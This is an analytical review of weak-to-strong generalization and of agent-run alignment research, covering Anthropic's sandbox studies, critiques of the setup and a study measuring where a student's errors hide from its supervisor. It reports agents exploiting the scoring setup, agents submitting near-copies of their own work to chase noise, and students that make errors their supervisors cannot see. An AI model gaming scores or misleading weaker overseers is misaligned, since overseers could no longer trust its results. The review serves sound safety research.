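Anthropic built its weak-to-strong sandbox to find out whether AI agents could do this kind of research. The first study, published in April 2026, used the sandbox's chat task and its two small Qwen models. The baseline was a PGR of 0.23, which two of the researchers had reached by tuning earlier methods by hand for a week.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, working code for the earlier methods, and access to the scoring server. The agents shared findings on a forum and could reuse one another's code, but nobody told them which experiments to run. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, their best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

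The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. They were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the published ones already running. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. But those hours would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, so the agents got much further for a similar cost.

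Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example. A second team of nine started without suggestions and soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team's best PGR was almost three times the human one, but well short of 0.97. With only one team in each condition, some of the difference could be due to chance.

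### Two of the agents' methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The highest-scoring one builds on CCS, the 2022 method that fits a probe to a model's activations without using labels. It works roughly like this:

1. Fit a CCS probe to the strong model's activations. The probe sorts the pairs of replies into two groups but doesn't reveal which group is which, so choose the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels.
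2. Compare the probe's answer with the weak label for each pair. Build a new training set that favors pairs on which the two agree.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on this set for one pass.
4. Try small random changes to the model's weights, and move the weights in the directions that make its answers more confident and consistent.
5. Do all of this with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

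The fourth step uses no labels. Its score for each pair of replies is:

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the model gives to the first reply being better, and q is the probability it gives to the first reply after the order is swapped. If the model gives reply A 90% when A comes first and reply B 20% when B comes first, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.72. A model that gives 90% to the first reply in either order scores only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.09.

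Most of the method's components appeared in earlier work, including CCS, filtering weak labels and combining several models. It also shares a weakness of CCS, because a model that always preferred the longer reply could be just as confident and consistent as one that preferred the better reply. The weak labels presumably help prevent this, since they determine how to read the probe and what the student learns first.

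Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how much to trust each weak label. It has the untrained strong model choose the better reply, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It also estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's choices with the weak labels.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If, in similar cases, the supervisor picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 20% of the time when A is better, the chance that A is better falls to 44%. If the supervisor picks B equally often in both cases, its label carries no information and the chance stays at 70%. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then updates them using the student's predictions. Unlike OpenAI's confidence loss, this method can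 give the supervisor's labels more weight on some examples than on others.

Wen and colleagues say that most of the agents' ideas were simple and intuitive, but they call one, overlap density, "alien". It keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representations, for instance because similar examples have the same label. But Shin, Cooper and Sala had used the term "overlap density" in their 2024 paper on selecting data, and Lang and colleagues' theory had already explained why labels shared by neighboring examples might matter. The ideas behind the method were therefore familiar, though the agents may have combined them in a new way.

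### What repeated scoring does to a PGR

Anthropic chose this problem because it could score every attempt automatically with a single number, performance gap recovered (PGR). In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, lists weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and unsupervised elicitation as areas where PGR makes progress measurable. The team also hoped that better weak-to-strong methods would eventually help train agents to evaluate research that has no such score.

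But scoring every attempt also gave the agents information about the correct labels. They couldn't see the labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and use each PGR to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, data used to choose between methods. Some agents exploited the scoring setup, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

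Repeated scoring inflates the best result even when every attempt is honest. If a method's PGR varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.13 above the method's average. Luck on that scale can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily change which method ranks first.

For a method fixed in advance, PGR estimates how well an overseer could do with weak labels alone. The PGR of 0.97, however, is the best result of a search that repeatedly used the correct answers. An overseer without those answers could only use a method that had worked on some other task, so the methods' results on new tasks are more informative than the 0.97.

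### New tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the leading methods to the sandbox's math and coding tasks. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate on code than on math.

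The math result is good evidence that the agents' best method didn't merely exploit a quirk of the chat data. But all three tasks used the same two small models, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on other models.

Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 tested one method, again on chat preferences. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

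The published accounts disagree about which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Wen and colleagues identify it in the full report as the method based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. The full report is probably right, because it traces the failure to a specific step of that method. If so, Anthropic hasn't reported a production test of the method that did best on the small models.

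The failure was in the first step, eliciting the strong model's preferences before training. The model had to answer with a single letter, A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly. They hadn't yet tried letting the model reason before it answered.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic moved from one training problem to ten kinds of unwanted behavior. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce failures such as deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The models being trained were small and open, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

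Each team had up to 48 hours, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents couldn't use training data written by themselves or by any larger model. Existing benchmarks measured the result:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This resembles PGR, but there is no weak supervisor, so the baseline is the untrained model's own score and the ceiling is a perfect score. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average.

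The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Wen and colleagues had recommended in April that agents work with several datasets at once, and the new results support this, since the improvement didn't generalize when agents optimized for only one benchmark.

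Unlike in April, giving five agents different starting ideas, this time written by human researchers, didn't improve their results. A wider range of ideas wasn't associated with higher scores either. The tasks, the model and the setup had all changed, so it's hard to tell why the results differed from April's.

Most of the agents' methods stayed close to published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from 2023. The agents seemed to benefit from reviewing the literature and seeing one another's results. Without the initial literature review, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. In a separate comparison, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when they couldn't see one another's results. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they treat these differences as suggestive.

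### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Anthropic asked 28 human researchers to propose training methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

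However, the human researchers had only one attempt per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The first version of their paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the revised abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot".

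Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead on deception look larger than it was. The agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, which the summary compares with an average of 20% for all six human ideas. The best human idea closed about 68%.

The experiment doesn't show how people would do with the same number of attempts. Few would make that many, because a researcher costs $150 an hour, compared with about $4 an hour in model use for an agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

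### A weaker model that improves a stronger one

Opus 4.8 was far more capable than the models it trained in these experiments. Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train a stronger one, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability.

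Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. After each attempt, Anthropic's auditing tool Petri tested the trained model in simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior, and scored all ten failures together. The researchers rejected attempts that made any failure significantly worse or led the model to refuse too many harmless requests.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

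In the original weak-to-strong design, the strong model is trained on the weak model's own judgments. In this trial, Sonnet 5 wrote the lessons, but Petri judged whether they worked. The trial shows that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one when a good test is available. It doesn't show what would happen if the weaker model had to judge the stronger one's behavior by itself.

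The scores of 65% and 72% are also only loosely comparable. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit that produced its score, and 65% was its best result in more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's training had to cover many behaviors that the audit didn't measure. For the same reasons, Anthropic's estimate that Sonnet 5's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure should be treated with caution. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

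### Outside tests and criticism

No outside group appears to have published a reproduction of the 0.97 result, although Anthropic released the code and data. The nearest evidence comes from Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team ran groups of four to six Claude agents on other alignment tasks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes how agents began chasing random variation in their scores. One agent concluded its score was mostly noise, then submitted near-copies of the same work more than ten times in a row.

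In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular input, that would survive further training. Their first attempts already earned top marks, so the score stopped being useful almost immediately. The agents then devised harder tests of their own and used them to find better methods. A second run went similarly. This is only one task, but it suggests that maximizing a score can distract agents from what the researchers want.

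*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work with no score to maximize. Opus 4.8 agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents tended to add caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since.

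Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about research that looks right but isn't. They treat the April study as an example of early automation, in which people set the goals and agents optimize for a metric. Later, agents might themselves invent ideas like weak-to-strong generalization and metrics like PGR, and people would have to judge whether those metrics measured anything important.

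Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment about such questions is systematically flawed, and that agents trained for human approval will tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots, so several of their studies could agree and still provide little more evidence than one.

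## Where the analogy fails and what has been done about it

Running more studies won't reveal a flaw in the setup that all of them share, whether people or agents run them. Burns and colleagues identified two such flaws in their own design in 2023. The first, imitation saliency, is that future models may copy human errors more easily than today's models copy a small model's errors. The second, pretraining leakage, is that the pretraining data of today's strong models already includes examples of people doing many of the test tasks. Either flaw could make the published results better than a real overseer should expect.

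### Imitation saliency

A model trained on a large amount of human writing becomes good at predicting what people will say, including what they will get wrong. If people then label its training examples, it can learn either to give the right answer or to give the answer a person would give. The second fits the labels better because it also reproduces the labelers' mistakes. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting the small models that labeled their data.

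In EleutherAI's probabilistic account of the effect, weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts out favoring the truth. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the truth. Correct labels are equally likely under the truth and the supervisor's rules, so they leave the odds unchanged, but each wrong label is ten times as likely under the rules. Three wrong labels make the odds even, and a fourth tips the student toward imitation. If human opinion were as natural a target as the truth for a future model, the odds would start even, and one wrong label would tip it toward imitation.

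Burns and colleagues' most extreme test, in which every prompt contained the supervisor's answer, removed nearly all of the generalization. They also ran milder tests that kept the number of wrong labels fixed but changed which labels were wrong. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, students overfitted to them much faster than to a small model's errors. In another test, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate exactly. The student filtered out this noise but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. If a student like this were trained on human labels, it would correct slips of attention but keep misconceptions that the labelers share.

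It's hard to tell how often students already copy their supervisors' mistakes. In the paper's plots for language tasks, the supervisor is right roughly 60% of the time, and the student agrees with roughly 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student is then wrong on about 34% of all questions, including 28% where it makes the same mistake as its supervisor. But it may not have copied all of those mistakes, because both models get hard questions wrong. A fair measure of copying would subtract the mistakes that the ceiling model makes on the same questions, which the agreement plots don't show.

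The 2025 Alignment Forum post *weak to strong generalization* points out that if a strong model's pretraining data include a weak model's output, the strong model has already practiced imitating it. AI-written text is now common online, so strong models in recent copies of the design may imitate their weak supervisors more readily than those in the original did. That would make the recent copies a better analogy for humans supervising superhuman models, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

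The post proposes limiting how far weak labels can move the student in total, however many there are. In the example above, suppose the first wrong label counts in full, the second counts half, the third a quarter, and so on. All the wrong labels together can shift the odds by a factor of at most 100, so the odds still favor the truth by at least 10 to 1. The limit applies to correct labels too, so the student learns less from them. It also doesn't help a student that starts at even odds. The proposal is a theoretical sketch without experiments.

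### Pretraining leakage

GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained science questions similar to those in SciQ, so the weak labels only had to elicit an ability that people had already demonstrated in that data. A superhuman ability, perhaps acquired through reinforcement learning, would have no such human examples in the pretraining data and might be harder to elicit.

Their AlexNet test is the most direct attempt to remove this advantage. The students still beat their supervisor, but the test covered only linear classifiers of images. Yao and colleagues found that students needed pretraining to beat their supervisors, but the later checkpoints had both more general ability and more exposure to human answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

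Weak labels may mostly bring out behavior the model has already observed. This would explain the poor chess results with the smallest supervisors, since ordinary games often don't show the best move. But chess also has many possible answers instead of two, which could explain the results equally well.

A cleaner test would be to pretrain two language models on the same data, except that one model's data excludes examples of people answering questions in a particular subject, and then compare their PGRs on that subject. I expect this would be expensive because it requires pretraining a capable model twice, and no group appears to have done it.

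The forum post concludes, more pessimistically, that if weak labels work by steering a model toward the closest behavior in its pretraining data, they may produce human-level performance at most. It allows that models might exceed this limit by generalizing, since they can usefully answer questions that no one has asked before. Superhuman performance would then depend on how neural networks happen to generalize, which may differ from how people do.

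### MIRI's objections to sandwiching

In March 2021, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, commented on a draft of Cotra's essay. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was more positive than she had expected and agreed with her summary of his view as cautious relative optimism. But he would have preferred work that looked inside the model. He argued that GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, that nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it, and that training on human feedback only adjusts the model from outside, treating it as a black box.

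Cotra answered that there was room for both kinds of work. She had emphasized human overseers because the problem was concrete and researchers could easily tell whether they had made progress. She also changed the draft to present sandwiching as only one way of stating the problem.

Yudkowsky thought sandwiching might be an important test of how to use a system more intelligent than its overseers without letting it fool them. People who are harder to fool can check the outcome, but the check works only if the system can't fool them too and doesn't anticipate them, and if researchers don't retry until something passes. He also warned that success might depend on conditions that held only inside the experiment. The system might be too weak to model human psychology in detail, the researchers might have applied little optimization, or the training and test environments might have been the same.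 He wanted researchers to list such conditions.

Burns and colleagues later published a list of this kind. They assume, among other things, that pretrained models have no long-term goals, that the elicited concepts either are robust to optimization or don't need to be, and that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. They say these assumptions aren't necessarily valid.

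Later results have supported Yudkowsky's point about environments. In the text experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on unfamiliar data. Plain training recovered 11% of a four-point gap, and training with the confidence loss recovered less than 1%. A Bayesian method of combining three supervisors did worse than the weak model. The paper's remedy, RAVEN, recovered 75%, so the problem may be partly fixable.

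Evan Hubinger, the other MIRI commenter, worried that researchers who tried to build something useful would spend most of their time on task-specific engineering. He wanted them to work directly on getting models to reveal everything they know instead. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem. She thought that a goal like "make the model honest" might lead people to correct errors they could already notice. Hubinger was partly persuaded but still expected a lot of wasted engineering. Most copies of the designs used benchmark questions, which avoid the product engineering he feared but lack the practical usefulness Cotra wanted.

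### A student that misleads its supervisor

A capable student might give wrong answers on purpose where its supervisor can't notice. Yudkowsky hoped that tools for reading a model's internal workings would give at least some warning. Hubinger thought it would be too late once a model was trying to trick the tools, and wanted to use them during training to stop models from reaching that point. Cotra was wary of this because training a model to look good to the tools could make them unreliable.

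*Super(ficial)-alignment* looks for a related pattern in small models. Its researchers trained students to prefer harmless replies, using a weak supervisor's labels, and then repeated the training with a second goal that partly conflicted with the first. The second goal made the students get some answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The deception score measures where these losses fell:

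deception score = losses where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one doesn't / all losses

A model "knows" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives the better reply a probability of at least 75%. The score is the share of losses caused by the second goal that fall in the area only the strong model knows. If 40 of 100 such losses fall there, the score is 0.4.

In the reward modeling tests, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened. First training an intermediate model lowered them somewhat, but using only the supervisor's correct, confident labels did not.

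The researchers count any positive score as deception, which seems too generous. If only the strong model knows the answers to 40% of the questions, losses scattered at random would produce a score of 0.4. They partly address this by showing, for one supervisor, that the score grew faster than that share of questions did. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation is that where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, its labels are uncertain or often wrong, so they give the student only a weak preference for the better reply. A competing goal can easily overturn that preference, even if the student has no representation of what its supervisor knows. Using only confident labels wouldn't help, because the student would then get no training in the area where the losses occur. The researchers acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their tests without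 a conflicting goal, where they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels.

The experiment therefore shows that a student can make most of its errors where its supervisor can't see them, which is dangerous whatever the cause. It doesn't show that the student meant to mislead anyone. Testing that would require a student with a goal known to the experimenters and a reason to hide it.

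### Checking success without gold labels

Every positive result in this field depends on correct answers that a real overseer wouldn't have. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model generalizes as intended, someone has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. But an overseer with plenty of reliable labels could train the model on them directly.

The objection is strong but not decisive, because checking a model takes fewer labels than training one. Suppose experts spend months establishing the correct answers to 300 questions. If a model gets 80% of them right, its true accuracy on similar questions is probably within about five points of that. The same 300 answers are much less useful for catching rare failures, since a model that does something dangerous once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of passing all 300 checks. They also wouldn't expose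 a model that fails only on questions the experts can't answer.

Burns and colleagues suggest looking for properties of good generalization that can be checked without labels. A student's answers should be consistent with one another, for example, and the concept behind them should be natural to the model. The tests of unsupervised elicitation show that relying on these properties alone is risky, because a misleading but salient feature can also satisfy them.

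### Human supervisors and open-ended tasks

The 2023 paper ends with a list of future work. One item is to replace the small supervisor with people, for instance by having third-graders supervise the strongest models, and to see whether the results look similar. Nobody appears to have tried children. The closest study is *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), which used both small models and people working under time limits as unreliable supervisors. Its method works as follows:

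1. Researchers fine-tune a model on the supervisor's flawed demonstrations.
2. The model writes alternatives, and comparison feedback decides which of them should replace the originals.
3. Researchers retrain the model from scratch on the improved set, then repeat the process.

With unreliable comparisons, the rival method, DPO, has to either keep the model close to its starting point, which limits improvement, or let it move further and risk over-optimization. Refining the data worked better than DPO when small models were the supervisors, and also when people were, which is some of the best evidence for the analogy. However, this result only compares methods and doesn't measure how many human errors the students copied.

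That study also makes progress on the next item, open-ended tasks, as do the experiments on written math solutions and the agent experiments of Ye and colleagues. But researchers have mostly chosen short tasks or ones with automatic checks. A long research report or a large program would be a much harder test because the work is difficult to judge.

### Optimizing against the reward model

It is still largely unknown whether a reward model trained on weak labels would hold up in reinforcement learning. The best-of-four test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* was mild. If one reply in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model overrates, such a reply will appear among four candidates only about 0.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning could train the model to produce the same flaw constantly.

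*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* uses four training pipelines, including RLHF and a version that uses AI feedback. It relates errors to how confident the student is and how much it disagrees with the supervisor. This could help an overseer see where errors are likely, but it doesn't measure how much optimization a learned reward can withstand. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* tries to avoid over-optimization by training only on selected tokens, which reduces optimization pressure but doesn't measure that limit either.

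### Scaling laws and error estimates

A scaling law would let researchers predict results for large models from results for small ones. Yao and colleagues cite theoretical work on such laws, but nobody seems to have fitted one to weak-to-strong results and then tested it on a much larger gap. This may be difficult, since in the original experiments PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess.

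Outside groups could start testing gaps of the size needed, because suitable open models exist. OpenAI's plan might only require bridging a gap of about 10,000-fold in effective compute. By EleutherAI's rough rule that compute grows with the square of model size, that is a factor of 100 in parameters, compared with 16 in EleutherAI's own experiment. A half-billion-parameter model supervising a 50-billion-parameter one would cover it.

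Researchers have made more progress on estimating a student's error without labels. If their assumptions hold, Charikar and colleagues can predict how much a student will improve on its supervisor from how much the two disagree. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead compares the two models' internal representations. The supervisor's errors come partly from what its main features miss, and the student repeats those errors where its own main features can express them. Measuring this overlap requires no task labels, and in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models, the overlap correlated strongly with student performance.

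The same paper shows why this falls short of an error estimate. Under favorable conditions:

student's error ≈ student's distance from the ceiling model + ceiling model's error

The overlap helps predict the first term, but calculating the second requires correct labels. An overseer could use the method to choose the best of several supervisors, but they still wouldn't know whether the resulting student was wrong 5% or 25% of the time. The method also needs access to the supervisor's internal representations, which isn't possible when the supervisor is a person.

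### The unexplained reward-model result

Nobody has explained why plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap in OpenAI's reward models. Burns and colleagues' partial fixes suggest that the concept wasn't salient enough and that students overfitted to the weak labels. Later studies recovered more, but they don't explain the earlier result because both the data and the students were different. Repeating the experiment on the same public preference data with one model, before and after assistant training, would show whether the later students' prior assistant training matters. Without OpenAI's dataset, outsiders still can't rule out the data as the cause. According to the forum post, one of the 2023 authors had stopped working on the method because it sometimes doesn't work.

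### Which way the flaws push the results

Imitation saliency, pretraining leakage, testing students on familiar data, and using correct labels to choose methods probably all bias today's results upward. The size of the bias is very uncertain, and a real overseer's result could fall anywhere between the published figures and the near-zero recovery in the extreme test of imitation.

Other differences could bias the results downward. Human overseers can question a model before judging it, but a weak supervisor can't. Most copies use small students, although the confidence loss worked best with the largest ones. More capable models may also represent concepts such as honesty more clearly, which would make those concepts easier to elicit. I doubt these downward biases cancel out the upward ones, but no experiment has compared them.

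Deliberate deception and heavy optimization would make results worse, but no one has convincingly measured either in the weak-to-strong setting. Imitation saliency, meaning how easily the strong model can learn to imitate its supervisor's errors, would be much easier to measure. Researchers could collect labels from people and from a small model on questions with reliable answers, and match the two sets for accuracy. They could then train the same strong model on each set and count how many of the wrong labels it reproduced, subtracting the mistakes it makes when trained on correct labels. If it copied the people's errors more often, the difference would be the first direct estimate of how much better results look with small-model supervisors than with human ones.
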